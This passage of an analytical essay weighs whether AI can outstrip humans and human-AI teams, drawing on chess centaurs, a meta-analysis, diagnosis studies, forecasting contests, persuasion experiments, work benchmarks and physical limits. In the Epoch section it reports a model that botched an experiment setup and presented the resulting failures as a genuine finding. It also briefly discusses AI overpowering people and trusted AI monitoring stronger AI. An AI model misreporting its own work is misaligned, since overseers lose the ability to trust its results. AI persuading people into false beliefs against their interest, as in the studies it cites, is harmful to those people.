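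Genewein and colleagues set it aside partly because it sets such a high bar and partly because its name is misleading. Even if people could add no thinking of their own to a system's work, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile, so they deny that people would be obsolete in the ordinary sense.

### The human contribution

A little algebra shows what is and isn't informative about Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Take any task with a score:

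- S(H) is the person's score without AI.
- S(A) is the AI's score without the person.
- S(H+A) is the score of the person working with the AI.

Suppose that the person may hand in the AI's answer unchanged, that this costs nothing, and that the person does so whenever it is the best option. Then the pair can't do worse than the AI:

S(H+A) ≥ S(A)

In these conditions, AI never outscores people who work with it, and neither would a thermostat, a calculator or a machine a million times as capable as any person. This follows from how the comparison is set up, so we can't use it to estimate the gap between people and AI, just as we can't use the speed of airline passengers to estimate how fast people can run.

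The useful quantity is the human contribution, which is S(H+A) − S(A), or what the person adds to the AI. Its counterpart is what the AI adds to the person, S(H+A) − S(H). Here are three invented cases:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Human contribution | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 60 | 20 | 65 | 45 | 5 |
| Equal partners | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Strong AI | 60 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 35 |

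The pair does at least as well as the AI in every row, so the claim is equally true in all three. But the person does most of the work in the top row and none in the bottom one. Subtracting the person's contribution from the AI's gives the ordinary gap between them, which runs from −40 with the weak AI to +35 with the strong one.

The inequality can also fail in practice, because deferring to an AI has drawbacks and people don't always know when to do it. Suppose that an AI answers 90% of questions correctly, and that a person overrides it on 20% of them and gets 60% of those right. If the person picks questions to override at random, the pair scores 84%, six points less than the AI alone. If the person's 20% includes all of the AI's mistakes, the pair scores 92%. The person's answers are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the person can tell when the AI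 is wrong. Only experiments can show how good real people are at that.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be much easier to control if it isn't meaningfully more capable than people who have AI's help. The inequality can't support this conclusion, because it assumes that the AI is helping and that people can defer to it. Writers who warn about superintelligence are worried about a system that works against people.

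A different version of the claim would support it, namely that people might be able to control a powerful new AI with the help of other AI systems they already trust. Narayanan and Kapoor mention research on using simpler, more reliable AI systems to watch over more capable ones. Whether people with a trusted AI can keep up with a stronger AI they don't trust is a real question about the size of a gap, and it could turn out either way.

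### What the score leaves out

A person who adds nothing to an AI system's score may still have chosen its task. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They point out that anyone who has paid an outside firm to write software knows how much of the effort goes into specifying exactly what they want. A benchmark doesn't measure this effort, because somebody has already written the question before the test begins.

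The score also doesn't show whether the person can check the result. Two people could hand in the same correct proof from an AI, one after following every step and the other without reading it. They would get the same score, but only the first would have noticed an error if there had been one. Software can check some kinds of work automatically, including mathematical proofs in a suitable format, so people don't always have to follow the steps themselves, but they still have to make sure the theorem is the one they wanted. Something like a business plan is much harder to check, because it may take years to prove right or wrong.

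Finally, some tools can change or act without their users' involvement. Otto's notebook contains only what he puts in it, and it does nothing on its own. Clark and Chalmers ask, without giving a definite answer, whether Otto would believe something that somebody else had written in it. Users of a commercial AI are in that position whenever the company updates the model. An AI agent can also send messages or spend money while its user is asleep.

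Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't necessarily restore control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that under such a rule people tend either to approve everything automatically or to lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, limits on what a system may access, and automatic cut-offs. If an AI does all the work and its user approves everything, the pair gets the same score as the AI alone. Calling the pair "people working with AI" hides that the person is no longer deciding anything.

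### Choosing a definition

People with tools are superintelligent by the standards of the Ice Age and not by their own, so the date of the standard has to come with the answer. Which standard to use depends on what one wants to know:

| Question | Who or what to compare the AI with |
|---|---|
| How does a machine's thinking differ from a person's? | A person with the same tools as the machine, such as paper, books and a calculator |
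| How far has technology advanced since a given year? | Groups of people with that year's technology |
| Will people still improve the results? | The same AI with people helping it |
| How much can people achieve if AI works for them? | People without AI, to be set against people with it |
| Could an AI overpower the people of its time? | Everyone else alive, with the technology that they actually control |

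In the last case, the human side should include other AI systems that people can rely on, since these may be people's best defence. It should not include the AI in question, because that would assume people had kept control of it.

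## Do people equipped with AI keep up with AI on its own?

To measure what a person contributes, a study has to test both the AI alone and a person using the AI on the same task. Many studies skip the AI-only test and compare people who have AI with people who don't. That shows how much the AI helps people, but not whether they improve on what it does alone. Chess players have been comparing AI alone with people using AI for longer than anyone else.

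### Centaurs in chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed one of Kasparov's main advantages.

Chess players came to call teams of people and computers centaurs. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to people, computers and any combination of the two. Several grandmasters entered with strong programs, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. Kasparov, in "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010), attributed their success to their skill in working with the computers and getting them to look deeper at the positions that mattered.

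A human-computer team still won a large freestyle event in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Since then, engines' mistakes have become too rare and subtle for people to catch. In top correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly every game is now a draw.

In chess, people therefore kept contributing well after machines overtook them. A weaker player can improve a stronger one's results if the two make different mistakes and the weaker one can tell which move is better. People stopped contributing once they could no longer make that judgment.

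### A review of 106 experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
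|---|---|
| All 370 results | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creative tasks, such as writing | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

On average, combining people with AI gave worse results than using the better of the two alone. People with AI still beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. Many people improved with the AI's help but would have improved more by copying its answers.

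The second row comes closest to measuring what people contribute, because it compares people working with the AI to the AI alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding them lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. Two of the experiments illustrate the difference between that row and the next. In one, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%. People seem to have known when to overrule the AI only if they were good at the task themselves.

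Showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no clear difference. Creative tasks, which might look more promising, supplied only about a tenth of the results. Most of the experiments also predate modern language models. In most of them a person made the final decision on every case, so the averages are weak evidence about teams that divide the work in advance.

### Doctors and patients

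Medicine has better recent evidence. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google tested 20 doctors on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a doctor listed up to ten possible diagnoses, first unaided and then with either a search engine or a language model. The list included the correct diagnosis in about 34% of cases for unaided doctors, 44% with search and 52% with the model. The model alone reached 59%, so adding a doctor lowered its score by about 7 percentage points.

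People who used language models to assess medical problems did much worse than the models alone in a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the same cases directly, three language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Some users left out important symptoms when they described the case, and others ignored a correct suggestion.

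The patients' result reflects communication more than medical knowledge. The model alone received the whole case in writing, whereas a real patient has to work out which symptoms matter. In practice there is no "AI alone", because somebody has to describe the symptoms. A better model might ask better questions, which would shrink the loss without the patient learning anything.

Doctors can still improve on the models' diagnoses if a formula combines the two. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, pooled doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to miss different cases. Like the humans in the early centaurs, the doctors knew things that the models lacked, but a doctor who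 decides alone when to overrule a model can easily lose the benefit of that knowledge.

### Unavoidable error

All these tasks have a correct answer that a perfect mind could find. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance leaves little room to outperform skilled people at tasks without such an answer. They call the error that comes from chance "irreducible error" and, on that basis, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the forecasters work in teams and have simple automated tools.

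The argument is easiest to follow with the Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible. Someone who says 60% gets 0.22. A perfect forecaster would therefore beat this fairly good one by only 0.01.

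But the "true" probability depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose closer research would divide these events into two equally common kinds, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. A forecaster who could tell them apart would have an average penalty of about 0.15, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. An AI that reads more documents or notices more patterns could therefore lower this minimum as well as get closer to it.

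The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but asks why the limit should lie at the human level. It points out that the best person in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. Methods also improve. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records of prediction) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. Each group surpassed the one before. There was also no evolutionary pressure for our ancestors to achieve the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy.

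This history is a good reason not to assume that the current record is the limit. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, since runners also keep breaking records, by smaller and smaller margins. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left and calls it a well-chosen example. The two sides disagree less about forecasting than their general positions suggest.

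### Forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs two contests that bear on the first prediction. One is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions in which people and AI programs compete. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the top two places and a program from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a program a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a program won it, the first AI to do so.

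The strongest AI entrants are usually specialised systems that guide a commercial language model through a long research process. Simpler programs have done less well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, tracks the bots that Metaculus itself enters. The best of them ranked 37th in summer 2025, 23rd that autumn and 33rd in spring 2026, in fields of 500 to more than 1,100 people. Most entrants answer few questions, which makes these ranks less impressive. Among those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in spring, the best bot came 33rd out of 54.

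Fifty questions leave a lot to luck, so the second contest is more informative. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
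| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show which team was better. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best professionals still did slightly better than the best individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier.

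The Cup doesn't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, because it ranks individual entrants rather than teams. Wilson's contest includes a trained team, but neither contest gives people a fixed set of tools or compares how they do with and without those tools. The questions also go beyond geopolitics, such as one in spring about how many cars Tesla would deliver.

The meaning of the tie between the professionals and the bots depends on whether the professionals used AI. If they worked without it, people and bots are about equally good at forecasting. If they consulted it freely, the tie suggests that people added close to nothing to what AI could do alone. A third team that combined the professionals' forecasts with the bots' would show whether each set contained information that the other lacked.

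Other evidence points to a rough tie. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test comparing AI systems with superforecasters, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen.

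In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) questions how much ForecastBench's prediction-market questions measure. In these markets people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, and entrants receive that price before they answer. Dominus calculates that 442 of the entrants did worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The median superforecaster and one AI system came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the market price will tie even if one is more skilled.

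The failure to beat the price gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that the best forecasts leave little room for improvement. But a market price already combines the judgments of many people, and increasingly of AI systems too, and it isn't a theoretical limit. Astral Codex Ten repeats a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The founder said the AI couldn't repeat this, because it had already taken most of the easy money.

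So far the prediction stands, since a tie is not a meaningful lead. But people who reject it would also expect a tie at some point, as bots catch up with people and then pass them. The bots' score should stay close to zero if people are near the limit, and otherwise rise above zero as clearly as it once fell below. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer by about 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would count, or whether to discount an advantage that came only from people's limited patience or poorly calibrated probabilities, which leaves some room for argument.

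Forecasts that are equally accurate can also differ greatly in time and price. One AI forecast in the same post took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters would need weeks and charge thousands of dollars. Accuracy on ordinary questions also may not carry over to harder kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a conditional question, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are hard to score because at most one of the two election results being compared ever happens.

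### Persuasion against one's own interest

The second prediction has had no comparable test. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in most persuasion experiments have nothing at stake. Researchers may just ask people whether they believe a claim after talking to an AI. One study went slightly further and had the AI persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

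In the largest persuasion experiments of 2025, participants only reported their opinions or intentions and didn't have to give anything up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed opinions, mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, models argued for candidates in real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

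A smaller experiment did involve money. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers to a quiz. Another participant or a language model chatted with each person during the quiz and tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. The model succeeded more often, by about 7.6 percentage points, and people it steered towards wrong answers earned less.

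These people unknowingly acted against their own interest, losing a small bonus because they believed something false. Talking someone into a choice that they know will hurt them is harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor may have meant that, although their wording could also cover deception. The human persuaders had a financial motive but no training. A trained negotiator or an experienced fraudster would be a closer match for the prediction, and might have done better than the model.

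Ethics committees would not let researchers talk people out of their savings, so stronger evidence may have to come from real crimes. Fraudsters already persuade some victims to hand over everything they own, so the best human performance is high. Police and banks could compare how often people fall for scams run by AI and by experienced criminals, but they would need to know which scams were run by AI, and they would mostly hear from people who lost money.

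### A later statement from Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up on their thesis, in September 2025, a year before an AI won the Cup. In one heading, they warn that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not quite understand it. The thesis is mainly about how slowly society puts new technology to use, so a weak model doesn't confirm it and, by the same reasoning, a strong one wouldn't refute it.

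That reply is consistent as a claim about the speed of AI's effects, but it doesn't defend the two predictions, which are about ability. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI partly because they don't expect it to become superhuman at persuasion. If AI did pull far ahead of people in forecasting or persuasion, their argument about slow adoption could still hold, but their argument about control would be weaker.

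### Paid work

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we can learn much about jobs from tests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, and a lawyer's most valuable work can't be marked against an answer key. They argue that the easier a task is to mark, the less it resembles professional practice. Two recent projects try to address this objection by using real work.

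*Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video production. Each agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether its result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failed submissions were incomplete or had damaged files, and many others looked amateurish. These were the agents of October 2025, so the score is a starting point and doesn't measure current models.

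The index includes no trial of people working with AI, but we can estimate how much they might add. Suppose a freelancer can recognise which of the AI's results are good enough, submits those and does the rest of the projects alone. Every project would then meet the standard. The freelancer would add 97.5 percentage points to the success rate of the best agent of October 2025, and 50 points to that of an agent that succeeded on half of the projects. This estimate leaves out the time spent checking the AI's work, which could be considerable for something like an architectural plan.

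In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its researchers graded the results against the standard they expect of employees, with 100% meaning they could hand the task over to the AI. The leading models of October averaged 65%. The authors stress that this is a failure, because they would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

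One mistake shows why a person was still necessary. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who read only the conclusions might have believed them, but would have caught the error by checking the set-up.

The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that benchmarks can miss what matters at work. The models tested in October did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled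 to turn them into feasible experiments.

Epoch's test is harder than the Remote Labor Index in that an Epoch employee has to know what the organisation cares about, while a freelance client explains the job in writing. The claim that models fail at every task excludes making basic charts, which Epoch had already removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always make people look necessary, and the number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress than the average score.

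### Ideas from AI, checks by people

Mathematics has gone furthest in the other direction. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Given a set of towns and a price for each cable that could link two of them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. "Linear time" means doubling the size of the network only doubles the work, and "deterministic" means the method makes no random choices.

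Computer scientists already had a randomized method that ran in linear time and a deterministic one that came extremely close to it. Finding a deterministic method that ran in linear time had been a major open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson says that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who like him is a computer scientist, spent about two years on it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers then checked the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

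If we measure only whether the problem was solved, people contributed almost nothing beyond choosing the problem and checking the answer. Even the checking may not need people for much longer. Aaronson notes that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture that same day, in a form that a computer can verify to a stricter standard than journals normally require.

If we measure contribution by whether other people can understand and use the result, the three researchers contributed a good deal more. OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results in a single day in October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the next day that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet, including the computer-verified ones. Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards one of these results, found the AI's proof unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work.

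The minimum-spanning-tree paper doesn't show how much the rewriting helped, since it relies on the researchers' own account of who did what. Someone could measure this by giving one group of mathematicians the AI's original proof, a second group the human-edited version, and a third group a version the AI had simplified itself, then asking all three to apply the method to a new problem. If the third group did as well as the second, people would have no measurable advantage in explaining the proof either.

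## How far have machines passed living things, and what sets the limit?

Machines overtook animals and people at many physical tasks long ago, and we can measure their lead in units such as kilometres per hour. These cases form another reference class for AI, with more members than the comparison with chimpanzees. We can use them to ask how much further machines went after passing living things at a task.

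| Task | Living thing | Machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on land | Cheetah, about 100 km/h | ThrustSSC, a jet-powered car, 1,228 km/h | 12 times |
| Speed in level flight | Common swift, about 110 km/h | SR-71 Blackbird, a spy plane, 3,530 km/h | 32 times |
| Weight lifted | Strongest people, about 500 kg | Taisun, a shipyard crane in China, about 20,000 tonnes | 40,000 times |
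| Arithmetic | Person with pencil and paper, about one step a second | El Capitan, a supercomputer, 1.7 billion billion steps a second | over a billion billion times |

None of these machines stopped near the level of the living thing it passed. A cheetah's speed depends on muscle and bone, which a jet engine doesn't have. The AI Futures Project argues that the same holds for thinking. It compares treating the best human performance as the limit to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

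The example also shows that an ultimate limit is a poor guide to what engineers will achieve. Light travels about 27 million times as fast as the fastest runner, but the fastest car goes only about 30 times as fast as the runner. ThrustSSC has held the car record since 1997 because going faster takes much more power and few people have a reason to pay for it. The power needed to push through air rises roughly with the cube of speed, so going 12 times as fast takes about 1,700 times the power. Arithmetic on a chip meets no comparable resistance, and customers have kept wanting more of it.

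The leads range from 12 times to over a billion billion times, so an average would be meaningless. Each ratio also depends on which living thing the machine is compared with. A peregrine falcon can dive at more than 300 km/h, which would cut the spy plane's lead to roughly ten times. And anyone who lists such ratios will tend to pick tasks that suit machines and leave out things no machine does, such as growing from a seed, healing its own wounds or building copies of itself out of grass. The reference class therefore supports the claim that human level is not a natural stopping point, but it can't be used to estimate how far past that level AI will go.

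### Energy in flight and in thought

Living things still lead on some measures of efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten flying machines. A monarch butterfly can travel about 350 kilometres on a kilojoule, roughly a quarter of a food calorie. The best machine, the Airbus Zephyr S, a light solar-powered drone, travels 1.5 kilometres on the same energy, and a Boeing 747 travels two millimetres.

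That measure favours anything very light. Multiplying the distance by the flyer's mass is fairer to heavy flyers like the 747. In an earlier version, AI Impacts found that the wandering albatross beat every machine by this measure, by a factor of two to eight. In 2022 it added the Zephyr, which beat the albatross by a factor of 50.

But the Zephyr's score looks wrong. For an aircraft flying level in still air, the score equals its lift-to-drag ratio times its engine's efficiency, divided by gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²). Even with a perfect engine, the Zephyr would need a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100 to reach its score, while the best gliders reach about 70. The figure probably leaves out much of the sunlight the drone collected in flight. One of those gliders with a perfect engine would score about three times as high as the albatross, which gets help from the wind. Birds and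 machines are therefore probably much closer on this measure than the factor of 50 suggests. AI Impacts treats the results as weak evidence, because neither evolution nor the engineers were trying to maximise either score.

The brain is another efficient design. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700. But if the chip did an hour of a person's work in one minute, it would use 42,000 joules, compared with the brain's 72,000. The brain uses much less energy to learn. Over twenty years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A 30-megawatt data centre uses that much in seven minutes, and developers train leading models for weeks or months. However, they only have to train a model once to run many copies of it.

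Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. For example, a 747 is less energy-efficient than a butterfly but can carry hundreds of people across an ocean. Efficiency matters more when energy is scarce, so it may limit how many AI systems people can afford to run.

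### Faster parts

Bostrom's best-known figures on hardware compare the parts of a brain with those of a computer. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a modern processor goes through about 2 billion cycles:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 120 metres a second, and light travels at 300 million:

300,000,000 ÷ 120 = 2,500,000

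The summary in *Superintelligence 5* gives the second ratio as about two million. That figure is also roughly right for light in a glass fibre, which travels about a third more slowly than light in empty space.

A nerve signal takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could pass messages from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

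The firing ratio is much harder to interpret, because a processor cycle and a neuron's signal are different events, and because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. A 2-gigahertz processor cycles ten million times as fast as a neuron fires. But if it did one operation per cycle, a language model that needs 200 billion operations per word would take 100 seconds to write each one, while people say two or three words a second.

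Real AI chips avoid this by doing many thousands of operations in each cycle. A system that writes 100 word-parts a second is roughly 30 times as fast as a person speaking. That advantage is large but far below ten million times, and it measures only how fast the words come out.

### Copying and shared experience

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve:

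| | Digital mind | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | Can read several books in seconds | Needs hours for each book |
| Speed of thought | Rises with faster or additional chips | Fixed by the brain |
| Memory | Can memorise large parts of the internet | Forgets most of what it reads |
| Change of hardware | Can move to a better computer | Has one body |
| Copying | Can duplicate its program and everything it has learned | Must teach each newcomer |
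| Sharing experience | Copies can pool recordings, or the changes that learning makes to them | Must put experience into words |

The last two could matter more than raw speed. If 10,000 copies of a system each worked for a day and then pooled what they had learned, each would have 27 years' worth of working days to draw on. This would not equal 27 years in one career, because no copy could have used one day's lessons to choose what to try the next, and many might have learned the same thing. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to decide, because a recording may not show what would have happened after a different choice.

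Being able to take in so much information may also be a disadvantage for machines, as the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has suggested. People take in and give out information so slowly that they have to compress it into general ideas, which let them predict and plan. A machine that can take in everything may have less need to form such ideas. Training on human writing seems to supply many of them, but it is unclear whether it supplies enough.

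### Amdahl's law

A project speeds up only as much as its slowest parts allow. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about computers in 1967, and engineers now express it with a formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- S is how many times faster the whole project goes.
- p is the share of the original time that the faster part took.
- s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with nine years of thinking and one year of trials. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine years shrink to less than five minutes. The trials still take a year, so the project goes only about ten times as fast. The table shows other cases.

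| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99 | 9,900 |

In the 90% row, making thinking ten times as fast gives more than half of the possible gain, and going from a hundred times to a million adds very little. A hardware ratio of ten million could produce a tenfold improvement in one field and a ten-thousandfold improvement in another, because the share of time that people spend waiting matters more than the ratio.

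The formula assumes that the amount of waiting stays the same, but a better thinker might reduce it by designing one decisive trial where people would have run three, or by finding a way to simulate the trial on a computer. If good planning cut the year of trials to six months, the drug project would go 20 times as fast. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against assuming that faster thinking brings equally faster results, but a weaker one when the thinker also chooses better experiments.

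AI progress could also slow down. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AI systems doing AI research would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and that a better chip would still have to be made in a factory. Each new discovery might require a longer wait than the one before.

### Physical and mathematical limits

Any mind also faces limits that no design can remove. Genewein and colleagues sort these into six groups: basic physics, the pace of real events, the difficulty of moving matter, missing information, the difficulty of computation, and logic. Simple calculations show how differently these limits constrain a machine.

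Physics limits the speed of large machines more tightly than their energy efficiency. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2-gigahertz processor, so a larger machine can't keep all its parts in step at that speed. It must either slow down or let distant parts work separately. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the supercomputer El Capitan uses about six billion times as much for each arithmetic operation. Even if an operation erases several thousand bits, computers could in principle become about a million times as efficient.

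Missing information is one limit, because more intelligence can't supply measurements that nobody took. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times as accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times as large.

**Computation.** If each additional item in a puzzle doubles the work of checking every possibility, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more items. But finding a good answer often takes much less computation than finding the perfect one. Chess programs, for example, play superbly even though no computer can search every possible game.

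Two limits from logic also apply to a superintelligence. Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which programs run forever, and the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

These limits apply to people too, so they keep the gap small only where people are already near them, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe they are in forecasting. The limits also don't settle practical questions. For example, Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can't use them to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, because such a cure breaks no known law and nobody knows how hard it is to find.

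### Diminishing returns

A machine could be far from every hard limit and still gain little from further thought. Science offers some evidence of this. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted the important advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed.

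Other commenters proposed that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments required little more than putting a sheet on a base and attaching wires. Within a few years, a publishable result could require stacking several flawless sheets and then destroying the base. The original commenter instead blamed how science is organised, arguing that scientists can read only a tiny part of what others write, so most new work has no effect.

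If the easy discoveries are gone, machines will face the same harder problems as people. But if the trouble is that nobody can read everything, machines that can read several books in seconds and share what they learn might avoid much of that difficulty. The counts fit both explanations. They also reflect what later writers considered important, and people may call only a few advances in each generation important, however many there are.

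Computer chips provide a better measure. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies the number of components by about a million. Productivity per researcher has therefore fallen 18-fold if measured by percentage growth, but risen nearly 60,000-fold if measured by the number of components added.

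Genewein and colleagues add that 18 times as many researchers would be fairly easy to get if the researchers were programs. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This is a good reply to the claim that research must slow down for lack of researchers, but it accounts only for the researchers' thinking, not their experiments.

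Diminishing returns could also come from a shortage of new concepts. One of the report's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, has suggested that systems trained on human writing may only recombine ideas that people already had. The report calls it highly improbable that a model trained on an equally large body of text, but containing only the science from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but people also needed two centuries of experiments after Newton to get there, so a fair comparison would give the model those experiments too.

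### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answers. If AI can far surpass the best human work in any field, it should be able to do so in mathematics.

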